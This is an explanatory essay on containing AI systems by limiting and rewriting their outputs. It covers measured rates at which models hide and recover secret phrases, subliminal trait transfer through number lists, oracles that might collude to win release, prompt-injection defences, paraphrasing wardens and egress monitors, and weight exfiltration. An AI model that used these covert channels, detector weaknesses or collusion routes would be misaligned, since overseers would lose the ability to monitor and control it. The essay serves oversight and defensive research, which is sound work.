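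Across 7,200 answers, the second copy recovered 4,821 phrases, or 67%. The rate was 53% for GPT-5.4-mini, 59% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 89% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers also used a program to search the text for each phrase, and in 168 cases it found one that the second copy had missed, so an answer can contain a hidden phrase even when the second copy fails to recover it.

In 706 answers, the program could reconstruct the hidden phrase from patterns in the lengths or first letters of words, although the rules had not specified those patterns. Gemini wrote 675 of these answers. To check that the matches were not coincidence, Tailor and colleagues searched 1,500 answers for unrelated phrases and found none. However, they discovered some of the patterns only by studying the answers, so an overseer with a fixed list of known tricks would have missed them.

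Models also differed greatly in how well they recovered the hidden phrases. Across 158 answers that used one of these patterns, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written nearly all of these answers. A monitor from another company may therefore fail to read a message that a copy of the sender reads easily. This is a drawback of Dworetzky and Fridrich's advice to use a different detector, which is better for noticing that something is odd but may be worse for finding out what it means.

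Recovery rates exaggerate the danger for two reasons. First, a receiver can guess the hidden phrase without decoding it, as Gemini apparently did. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden phrase in 58 answers, Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only four times. Second, a message that is recovered may not have been well hidden. Some answers contained the encoded phrase as an obvious string of letters and digits, and one printed example that used a word-length pattern is so stilted that a careful reader would probably suspect something. However, the models were small and had no chance to practise, so the results are not an upper limit on what stronger models could do.

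### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

The senders so far all intended to send something, but information can also pass unintentionally. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats. They ask it to continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982" and keep only data that doesn't explicitly mention the trait. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In Cloud and colleagues' best-known test, the student named the owl in more than 60% of its answers, up from about 12%.

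Any fine-tuning might change a model's preferences, so the natural control is to train a second student on numbers from a teacher with no special trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports such controls for eight new tasks. Students of the animal-loving teachers acquired the preference in all eight, more strongly in some than in others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, using data from two-digit numbers and chemical symbols to Python code. Students often acquired similar traits along with the teacher's, so a student may change in ways that nobody thought to test.

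The effect seems to require a teacher and student built from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used numbers from a teacher based on OLMo to train a student based on a different model, Qwen. The table shows how often the student named the teacher's favourite animal in 5,000 answers.

| Teacher's favourite | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
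| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |

None of the three preferences passed to the student, and all became rarer. The numbers therefore probably don't contain a hidden reference to cats that any clever reader could find. They seem to carry traces of how one particular model works, which mainly affect models that work the same way.

A shared base model is not always enough for a trait to pass from teacher to student. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central finding, but the strength of the effect varied with the trait, the task and the model. It was much larger in Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and Ministral, a small French model, showed essentially none. The steering-vector study offers a partial explanation. Researchers can sometimes give a model a trait by adding a fixed pattern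 to its internal activity, and the traits they could not produce this way did not pass to students either.

It is also unclear how much the effect depends on the training method. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not publish the service's fine-tuning method. If the title is right, fine-tuning the whole model would be safer than LoRA, but the details of the original GPT results would remain unexplained.

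In subliminal learning, one model (the teacher) can pass a trait to another (the student) without deliberately sending a message. The teacher is asked only to continue a list of numbers, but its trait slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to imitate those picks can acquire the trait, because the same internal changes produce both. Looking for a motive would therefore not help an overseer, and questioning the teacher probably wouldn't either.

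The usual tests for hidden messages would also work poorly here. A person or model that reads the numbers finds nothing in them, and because the trait appears only after training, the steganographic gap would be zero if it measured only what readers do straight away. The risk arises when developers use a contained AI's outputs to train another model with the same base, which might be the AI's own successor. They can avoid most of the known risk by training a model with a different base. If they need the same base, they can first train a trial copy on the outputs and compare it with a control. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also presents a method, STIFLE, that identified and prevented the transfer in its tests without harming the student's performance on the task.

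## Can an AI's answers be kept small enough to be safe and still be useful?

Overseers who can't find a hidden message can still limit its size by accepting only small outputs. Armies and post offices once imposed such limits on soldiers, civilians and internees, mostly to save work. The forms they used are simple enough that we can count how many bits each could carry.

### Postcards and stock phrases

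In the First World War, the British army issued the Field Service Postcard, on which a soldier crossed out the printed phrases that did not apply. The Canadian War Museum's *Field service postcard* lists all of the roughly 15 phrases, including "I am quite well", "wounded" and "I have received no letter from you". The soldier could add dates and a signature, but the army threatened to destroy any card with anything else written on it.

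The soldier can keep or cross out each of 15 phrases, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible cards, or 15 bits. Most would make no sense. There are about ten sensible ways to mark the phrases on health, two for being sent to the base, eight for letters, telegrams and parcels received, two for whether a letter will follow, and three for missing letters. Together these give about 960 sensible cards, or about 10 bits. Each date that the soldier can choose freely from the past month adds about five more bits.

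According to The Postal Museum, the cards could pass without censorship because their text was so restricted, and 677,450 of them arrived in Britain in one week of 1916. Reading that many letters at the rate in the American manual of 1965 would have taken about 1,400 examiners six days.

Expeditionary Force Messages were cheap telegrams between soldiers and their families in the Second World War. Senders in Britain at first wrote their own text. In *EFM Telegram 1941*, Dobbs (2021) found from Post Office circulars that from 16 June 1941 messages to most countries had to consist of up to three numbered stock phrases. TIME reported during the war that the list had about 150 phrases, so each phrase carried about 7 bits and three carried about 22. In December 1942 the Post Office temporarily limited each message to one of six seasonal greetings, or 2.6 bits, because the previous year's Christmas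 traffic had overloaded the lines.

A few bits could still convey a good deal. For some wartime cables, both sides had a list of numbered messages, so the cable needed to carry only the numbers. In an example from TIME's *World War Numbers for Love*, 86 and 120 meant "Daughter born. I wish we were together on this occasion." According to *Cables to Soldiers*, a New Zealand newspaper report of June 1941, the new messages could be longer and more informative than the six free words they replaced.

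Where people could choose their own words, the authorities limited the length. The 1965 manual allowed censors in occupied areas to restrict family mail to one form a month, with 25 freely chosen words. American internment camps allowed 24 lines in a letter and seven on a postcard. Fiset explains that these limits kept outgoing mail from overwhelming the censors. Censors could return a letter that had a 25th line, but this happened less often once the government supplied forms with space for exactly 24.

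The table assumes ten words to a line, six characters to a word and one bit per character.

| Message | Sender's choice | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Christmas telegram, 1942 | One of 6 greetings | 2.6 |
| Field Service Postcard | 15 phrases to keep or cross out | 15 |
| Stock-phrase telegram | Up to 3 of about 150 phrases | 22 |
| Occupation form | 25 free words | 150 |
| Internee's letter | 24 lines | 1,440 |

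Shortening a message reduces its bits faster than it reduces the work of reading it. By the rough formula based on the manual's rates (two minutes per message plus one minute for every 64 words), a censor would need 5.8 minutes for the internee's letter and 2.4 for the 25-word form. The form has about a tenth of the letter's bits but takes two-fifths of the time to read. The postcard saved far more work because the censor had nothing to interpret.

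People may also work around strict limits, a risk that counting bits doesn't measure. The Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force warned that if severe restrictions lasted too long, people would develop secret channels outside the censors' control. Similarly, users of an AI whose answers are too short for their work might turn to a less restricted system.

### Choices the designers did not count

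The figure of 15 bits for the postcard assumes that a soldier could only keep a phrase or cross it out. But the poet Wilfred Owen agreed with his mother that he would cross out "I am being sent down to the base" twice if he was advancing to the front line.

The story is well supported. Ransom Center Magazine's *Postcards from France* (2012), from the archive that holds more than a dozen of Owen's cards, reproduces one with the double line. The First World War Poetry Digital Archive's catalogue entry for one of his letters, *Letter To Susan Owen* (2024), describes another arrangement between them, in which he used an agreed word to signal to her that the next lines concealed his location.

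If a soldier can leave each phrase alone, cross it out once or cross it out twice, there are 3¹⁵ possible cards, which raises the total from 15 bits to about 24. That is still too low, because a soldier could also cross out parts of phrases. On a card in the Postal Museum, James Hendry did this to say he was in good health and hoped "to be for a long time", which was harmless but was not one of the messages the army had printed. The card has about 56 words, so a soldier who could strike out any of them separately had up to 56 bits.

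By October 1918, Owen worried that his mother would read too much into the cards. He told her he did not want to send any "in case you suppose they mean in the Line". A card's arrival had become a signal, whatever he crossed out. Even when a form has no choices on it, the sender can still convey information by choosing whether to send it.

Software can enforce a list more strictly than the army could. If an AI has to choose from 32 answers, a program can pass on only the number of the chosen answer. The AI may still be able to signal by refusing to answer or by delaying, so the program should also release something at a fixed time.

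### An oracle that picks from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two ways to make an oracle safe, starting from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle can give one of the ordinary outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, which end the session, or e, which would eventually lead people to release it. Escape earns the highest possible reward, so an intelligent oracle will choose e. They assumed the oracle has unlimited intelligence because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

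Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can't choose e because it must pick from a list L of permitted answers, from which the overseers have removed anything that might lead to escape. To allow more general answers, the overseers can estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and accept only answers shorter than K. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating K, which makes this version much harder to trust than a list of company names.

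In one of their examples, the oracle predicts which company's shares will do best over the next week. Once the week is over, its reward is

(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it chose. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The design can also handle questions with no clear right answer. To find a promising research project, the overseers could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

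A simple calculation shows how useful such short answers can be. Suppose that people with a k-bit answer succeed at some task with probability q. Without the oracle, they could make up k bits at random and act on those instead. They would match the real answer with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so they would succeed at least q/2ᵏ of the time. If p is their best chance without the oracle, then

q ≤ 2ᵏ p.

Ten bits can therefore multiply someone's chance of success by at most 1,024. That is enough to tell a chemist which one of 1,024 candidate compounds works, but it would barely help a chemist who has no idea where to start. Low-bandwidth oracles suit people who have already reduced their problem to a list. The same bound applies to an accomplice trying to do harm, as long as no other information gets through.

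Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that their oracle can make its own predictions come true. If investors believe it and buy the shares it names, their buying alone may raise the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle can then determine the outcome.

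### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It removes the reward for manipulating people instead of the means.

The overseers ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random event, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, then occasionally hides the answer from everyone. In that case an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and the overseers shut it down before they read the answer. Its reward is

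R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that favours honest predictions. A common choice is S = −(F − o)², which penalises the square of the error.

Suppose F is equally likely to be 10 or 20 after an erasure. An answer of 10 has an average penalty of 50, since the squared error is either 0 or 100. An answer of 15 always has a penalty of 25, which is the lowest average of any answer. The oracle therefore maximises its reward by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its prediction. It gains nothing by persuading a reader, because people read its answer only when its reward is zero.

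The drawback is that people usually want to know about the world in which they do read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for those that people saw.

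The design therefore suits questions about outcomes a prediction can't affect, such as next month's rainfall. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require a question precise enough for an automatic system to score the answer, and a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The overseers must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the original oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the other oracle's answer.

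The counterfactual oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 lessons. More fundamentally, both designs assume that the oracle optimizes only its reward for the current session, and neither includes a way to check this. If the assumption is wrong, the low-bandwidth oracle can still only choose from a short list, but the counterfactual oracle has a channel of any size and no remaining safeguard.

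### How safe answers add up

An oracle that answers N questions from the list L can send up to

N log₂ |L| bits.

Each answer chosen from a list of 32 carries 5 bits. Thirty answers carry as much information as the 25-word occupation form, and 288 carry as much as an internee's letter. A team that asked 100 questions a day would receive as much as the letter holds in less than three days.

Splitting a question between several oracles does not solve this. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine overseers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The overseers ask one oracle for half the answer and another for the rest. If they can't check either half alone, each oracle can instead supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message leads to their release. The oracles may not have to communicate, since each might work out the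 same message independently.

Overseers can check each answer and settle its reward before asking for the next. This works best when a question has one right answer, because the oracle then loses its reward for a false answer. If several answers are equally good, the oracle can choose among them to send a hidden message and still pass every check. Overseers therefore need to limit the combined size of the answers as well as the size of each one, and Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion is one way to set the combined limit.

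### Numbers and options instead of text

Developers of AI agents now use short answers to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an e-mail or web page so that an agent reading it will follow them. One defence splits the agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and a privileged model, which has the tools but never receives the material. The quarantined model is in effect a contained AI, and the developers have to decide what it may pass on.

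In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) rank outputs by how much information they can carry, with a yes or no carrying less than a choice from a list, and a choice from a list carrying less than free text. Their system, FIDES, labels every piece of data with its type, whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. A policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted e-mail, because the answer limits the e-mail's influence to one bit. The same policy can stop the agent from basing any important action on free text from that e-mail.

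With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks and attacks. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. When the researchers turned the policies off, the extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3%.

Some tasks need more than a short answer. An agent can forward three e-mails without reading them, because the steps are the same whatever the e-mails contain. Costa and colleagues contrast this with a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, where the agent can't choose its next step without knowing what the tasks are. The agent can still do the work safely if a list of options covers every task, but otherwise it has to read the text or give up.

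In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tried to recover more of these tasks by letting whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list pass to the privileged model. They built three agents, and no attacks succeeded against any of them.

Their shopping agent reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. That leaves 121 possible outputs, or about 7 bits, per review. The agent then uses the median scores, so a single dishonest review has little influence. Their calendar agent receives a list of suggested meeting times, which could carry up to 63 bits if there are nine one-hour slots a day for a week.

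Small items add up quickly in the bug-fixing agent. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and lists suspicious places in the code, each with a file number and the first and last line. In a project with 3,000 files of 500 lines, each place carries more than 28 bits, so ten carry almost as much as two of the 25-word forms. Elsewhere in the agent, a planner that has not seen the bug report writes three plans, and a model that has seen it returns only the number of the best one, which carries 1.6 bits.

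Jacob and colleagues reason that a number can't contain an instruction, which is true if the privileged model treats it as a number. But any text can be written as a large enough number, so the restriction would not stop a receiver who knew the encoding. They recommend limiting the length of lists for a similar reason. They also exclude attacks that only mislead the agent with false information. If the quarantined model reports the wrong line of code, its report will still have the right format.

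The bug-fixing test also left out 65 feature requests from the original 300 problems. Those would probably be harder to handle this way, because a file number and a category give little information about a feature that does not exist yet.

Typed outputs can also leak in the other direction. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to stop an agent from directly sending confidential data to the wrong person, but an observer can still learn something from seeing which tools the agent calls and in what order. They considered blocking this kind of leak too restrictive. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing an agent with a reference version whose normal behaviour may already reveal some data. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing more through prompt injection. This is a reasonable standard for an attack from outside, but it allows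 whatever the reference agent leaks.

### One bit for the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt makes the strongest objection to all such limits. A limit on bits, he argues, may not limit harm at all.

He begins with Lampson's confined program, whose owner receives a copy of the customer's bill. Suppose the customer can't calculate the bill and can tell only whether it looks plausible. She can no longer prevent a leak, but she can still calculate how many bits the bill could carry. That limit is some comfort if the program is an ordinary one, because it has no reason to leak the most harmful part of her data rather than an arbitrary fragment.

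That reassurance no longer holds if the program and its owner can each reason about what the other expects. Suppose the data covers 1,000 loan applicants. Reporting whether a particular applicant will default would normally take about 10 bits to identify the applicant and one more for the prediction. But if both parties would expect the message to concern the most famous applicant, the program needs only the one bit for the prediction. Their shared expectations serve the same purpose as the soldiers' list of stock phrases, but nobody has to distribute a list beforehand.

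The bound q ≤ 2ᵏ p still holds, so one bit can at most double the owner's chance of success. But a strategic program looks for a fact where doubling is enough, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question that the owner would otherwise have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Schroeder de Witt accepts the classical limits on leaked information, but he argues that leaking little information means little harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the residual capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.

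Overseers would struggle to establish that a capable AI is not strategic, because planning and reasoning about others are part of what makes it useful. The evidence on shared knowledge is mixed. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably converged on the same choices in coordination games, but also preliminary work suggesting that success depends on repeated interaction and shared materials. Overseers can restrict both, but it is much less clear how they could restrict common knowledge.

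Schroeder de Witt argues that better AI will also help overseers, but mainly to monitor messages and reduce capacity, while agents get better at using the remaining capacity to cause harm. Overseers can now test an AI by posing as an accomplice to see whether it responds, but this may stop working if agents can authenticate their messages and so recognise the impostor.

His answer underrates capable overseers' ability to identify the most damaging facts in advance and keep them from the AI. An AI can't leak a diagnosis that it has never seen and can't infer. Withholding the diagnosis would not work for a medical AI that needs it. In such cases, Schroeder de Witt seems right to conclude that designers should assume some messages will get through and limit the damage a receiver could do with them.

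### Secrets too large to leak

Reducing the residual capacity far enough is much easier when the harm requires many bits. A thief who wants a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets little from even a million bits, however carefully chosen, because no small part of the weights is a working model. A terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to leak at one bit a second.

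This leaves room for a useful amount of traffic. If the overseers allowed about 25,000 bits a second, or roughly eight 500-word answers every second, a terabyte of weights would take ten years to leak. At a million bits a second, it would take three months. In 2025 Anthropic included limits on outbound bandwidth in its safeguards for model weights.

Even here, ordinary work can produce enough output to leak a model's weights. At the rate assumed earlier, 30,000 agents produce about 52 billion bits a day, enough to leak a terabyte in five months if every bit were part of the leak. If the agents had to preserve the visible meaning of their outputs and could hide only 50 bits in every 3,000, the leak would take about 25 years. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut both times to a quarter, though the model might then work slightly less well.

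Limiting bandwidth does much less for the short secrets on the same computers, such as a password that lets someone raise the limit.

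## Is it better to rewrite every output or to look for suspicious ones?

Overseers who need longer answers than a short list allows can alter each answer before releasing it. A monitor that does this is called an active warden. Unlike the passive warden of the prisoners' problem, it can destroy a hidden message without finding it. One way to do this is normalisation, which means rewriting outputs into one standard form so that free choices of form carry no information. For example, if a program changes every "however" to "but", the AI cannot use the choice between the two words to send a message.

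### What censors changed

Under the American manual of 1965, a cable censor could remove the parts of a message that broke the rules and have the rest retyped. The Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force told censors to keep the original word count, which appeared in the cable's preamble, from the recipient. That number could have revealed the cut, and the sender could also have chosen it as a signal. The bill did not reveal the cut either, because the cable company still charged for every word the sender had submitted.

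Senders had to use permitted languages and everyday wording, which ruled out groups of cipher letters. Censors could also hold a cable for a set time and then pass it without marking the delay. This spoiled urgent news but did little to hide when the sender had written, because censors normally left the date and time in the preamble unchanged.

Radio posed a harder timing problem, because a spy could phone a station and ask for a particular song at eight o'clock, and the signal would reach anyone in range, including a submarine crew. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) asked stations to refuse all music requests made by telephone, telegram or word of mouth. Stations could honour written requests if they held them for an unspecified time, staggered their order and rewrote any text they read out. Anniversary greetings had to go out on a different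 day from the anniversary. Quiz programmes with a studio audience of fewer than 50 were to choose contestants in a way that guaranteed nobody a turn, so that an agent in the audience could not count on reaching the microphone.

Censors also made small changes to things that looked harmless. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) mention in *On The Limits of Steganography* that postal censors deleted the X's from lovers' letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The reply revealed that the original wording had carried a hidden signal, which the change had destroyed.

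| Measure | Hiding place it closed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Retyping a cable and concealing its original word count | The deleted words and the original length | The length of cables that passed uncut |
| Requiring permitted languages and everyday wording | Ciphers and languages no censor could read | Open codes |
| Holding and reordering song requests | The time and order of broadcasts | Which song the listener chose |
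| Rephrasing a telegram | The exact words | The news itself |
| Moving the hands of watches | The times they showed | The number and type of watches |

### Changing what nobody will miss

Network engineers turned this practice into the principle that a warden should preserve what honest users need and alter everything else, which Los Alamos National Laboratory described as "extraneous or ambiguous information". Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, defined minimal requisite fidelity as the degree of accuracy that users will accept but that still destroys hidden messages.

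How well rewriting every output works depends on whether the warden knows exactly what the honest user needs. Internet packets follow published standards, which reserve some bits for future use. A warden can set those bits to zero in every packet without affecting honest users. Fisk and colleagues concluded that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in such structured material. Images have no such standard, so the warden can only make changes too small for people to notice. Adding random noise is reasonable for a photograph, but it would ruin a packet if it changed the address.

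The chemist's melting point from the beginning is structured in this sense. If the chemist needs only two decimal places, a program can round off the other two. Those two digits have 100 possible values, so rounding removes 6.6 bits that could have carried a hidden message.

Small alterations can badly damage a hidden message, even in unstructured material. Anderson and Petitcolas deleted or duplicated one sound sample in 500 in recordings of classical music. Neither they nor their colleagues could hear the difference, but the change shifted the samples enough to disrupt a typical scheme for hiding copyright marks. A sender can respond by repeating the message many times.

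If a sender has no secret key to conceal where a message lies, spreading it over a longer text or recording lets the warden disrupt it by altering a smaller share of the whole. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that the number of errors needed grows no faster than the square root of the length. If the text or recording becomes 100 times longer, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors.

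### Rewriting everything, or only what a detector flags

For a language model's answers, the natural active warden is a second model that paraphrases them. In *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), Dimgba and Williams describe two earlier tests. In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt tried paraphrasing against encoded reasoning, in which a model hides its working in ordinary-looking text, and found that paraphrasing could substantially restrict hidden communication. In 2025 Mathew and colleagues trained models to collude despite oversight and paraphrasing, which did not consistently stop them.

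Dimgba and Williams studied an overseer that paraphrases only the answers a detector flags as suspicious. They generated 160 ordinary answers with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and tried to hide a message in each answer in three ways. The first method hid about one bit in every token by restricting which tokens the model could choose. The second swapped synonyms and hid only one to four bits in a whole answer. The third inserted invisible characters, which a simple filter can delete. The main comparison used the 104 answers on which all three methods worked.

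An even smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, did the rewriting. The detector combined 17 measurements, most of which measured how probable the text was under two other models. Dimgba and Williams ran the detector at a sensitive setting and at a cautious one meant to flag only 1% of innocent answers. The table shows how many of 104 messages each policy stopped the receiver from recovering in full.

| | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
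|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Innocent answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

At its cautious setting, the detector led to one rewrite among the synonym-coded answers and one among the innocent answers, which was no better than picking answers at random. The sensitive setting did better, but it led to rewrites of a third of the innocent answers and still let through nearly a third of the synonym messages. A better rewriter would not have stopped those messages, because the detector never sent them to it.

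A detector that can't stop single messages can still help identify a sender who hides many. Given one synonym-coded answer and one innocent answer, the detector scored the coded one higher 73% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the group averages are about 0.85 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of 25 answers from one sender would widen that gap to more than four standard deviations, which is strong evidence if all 25 carry messages. By then the sender could have leaked 25 to 100 bits, unless the overseer had been rewriting the answers regardless of their scores.

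An overseer can therefore rewrite every answer to stop the messages and run the detector on the originals to identify the senders. This requires keeping the originals, because rewriting removes the evidence along with the message. Cable censors did something similar when they kept the original of each cable they censored.

Dimgba and Williams also tested an attacker that could react. In four rounds with 48 answers, the attacker learned whether each message had arrived and could then choose another method from a fixed list. Attackers that kept using the same method delivered 10 bits in the last round, while those that switched between token choice and synonyms delivered 19 or 20. This fits a defence that is strong against one method and weak against another. However, the result is inconclusive because the whole gain came from six or seven answers and was not statistically significant after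 correction for multiple comparisons, and the detector had trained on the same answers.

The same test compared fixed rewriting with randomly varied rewriting. The idea of varying the rewriting comes from network security, where some hidden channels adjust automatically to get past filters, as *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes. A warden that keeps changing its rules should be harder to adjust to. Random variation gave no clear advantage in this test, but four rounds were probably too few to tell.

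The result of 103 out of 104 is encouraging, but it applies to small models and simple codes that nobody had designed to survive paraphrasing. It also counts a failure whenever one decoder could not recover the whole message. For the token-choice method, there is some evidence that little of the message remained, since only 49.6% of the bits the decoder returned after fixed rewriting were correct, about the same as guessing. A receiver can guess a one-bit synonym message correctly half the time.

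### Combining the defences

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a monitor that combines rewriting, detection and a limit on bits. Metere works at Enclawed, the company that makes the system, so the results are a developer's tests of its own product. Every outgoing text passes through a series of stages:

1. The monitor standardises the text. It deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts the fields of structured data in a fixed order.
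2. It looks for passwords, near-copies of earlier messages and blocks of characters that look random.
3. It rephrases the text, either by replacing listed synonyms and grammatical forms with a standard choice or by having a language model reword everything.
4. It controls when the message leaves, by adding a random delay or by releasing messages at a steady pace.

The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. A block of 43 random-looking characters could hold 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. If a destination's budget refilled at 100 bits a day, an agent that had used it up would have to wait about two and a half days to send another block. Metere deliberately overestimates how much a message could hide, so an innocent attachment can also use up the budget.

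Metere measured the residual capacity by building 15 programs that hide random bits and a decoder for each. The altered output goes through the monitor, the decoder runs on the result, and Metere calculates the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because a decoder that guesses 100 bits might get 55 right by luck. The usual formula, 1 − H(0.55), would then give 0.007 bits per bit sent for a channel that is completely closed. Metere's calculation corrects for small samples and gives exactly zero if the decoder always returns the same answer.

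With every stage switched on, the residual capacity was zero for 14 of the 15 programs. That result applies only to those 14 decoders, and a better one might recover something they missed. The language-model rephraser, which should remove the widest range of hidden messages, was not in the benchmark because its output varies from run to run. The synonym result therefore comes from the fixed rules, which cover only the words and forms on their list.

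By default, the monitor rewrites only what it can standardise safely, to avoid damaging code, tables and data files, and logs anything else that looks suspicious. With these settings, it flagged every message hidden in synonyms, extra spaces, repeated punctuation or random-looking blocks, but all of them got through intact. Stopping them would have required someone to read the log and act on it.

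### Why images and audio are harder

Images and audio contain far more detail than people notice, and most of it has no standard form. Metere's image filter reduces each colour value from 256 levels to 64, which changes it by at most two units. This erases messages in the two lowest bits of each value. A sender could use the next bit up instead. The filter could remove that bit too, but each further bit it removes doubles the largest change to a colour value.

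Some signals are in features that people do notice. An agent that sends a series of charts could encode a message by making each one slightly lighter or darker. The monitor can't remove this channel without giving every image the same brightness, so it rounds the average brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves up to 3 bits per image. Rounding to two levels would still leave up to 1 bit.

The order of the images can also carry a message. Four images can be sent in 24 different orders, enough to encode about 4.6 bits. Metere sorts the images by a hash, a number calculated from each file's contents, and considers this channel closed. But an agent could keep making small changes to the images until their hashes sorted into the order it wanted. Shuffling the images at random would be safer.

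For audio, the filter removes sounds too high, too low or too quiet for people to hear. In the test with ultrasonic tones, this cut the decoder's accuracy from 100% to 53%, close to chance. Data can also be encoded as audible tones that pass for music, and Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish these from real music. The monitor therefore filters all media except what an approved program, such as a speech synthesiser, has cryptographically signed. If an attacker takes over the approved program, its signed output goes through unfiltered.

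Whatever the material, the monitor also can't stop an agent from signalling by staying silent.

### Fixed windows, padding and templates

In *AgenticOS* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, propose building similar controls into the operating system. An agent can't open a network connection itself and has to request a specific operation, such as sending a message, that it declared before starting. The system groups outside requests into fixed time windows, pads outputs to fixed sizes and, for sensitive work, makes outputs fit a template.

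Standardizing the timing and length of messages could reduce how much information an agent can hide in them. An agent that can send one message at any minute of the day has 1,440 choices, or 10.5 bits. Releasing messages only once an hour reduces this to 24 choices, or 4.6 bits, but delays the average message by half an hour. An answer of any length up to 3,000 characters can carry up to 11.6 bits in its length alone. Padding it to a multiple of 1,000 characters leaves three possible lengths, or 1.6 bits.

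AgenticOS is a conceptual design with no experiments, so it provides less evidence than Metere's benchmark. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still send information by choosing among several legitimate summaries, and they write that the realistic goal is a low-bandwidth channel that overseers can monitor.

### Recomputing the answer

An overseer who has a trusted copy of the model can also check whether the model would have produced a given answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this check to catch an attacker who has taken over the model's server and is leaking the model's weights through its answers.

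The check relies on how the software picks each token. In one common method, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all the random numbers, so a trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. If the attacker swaps a token to encode part of the weights, the two servers' outputs will differ.

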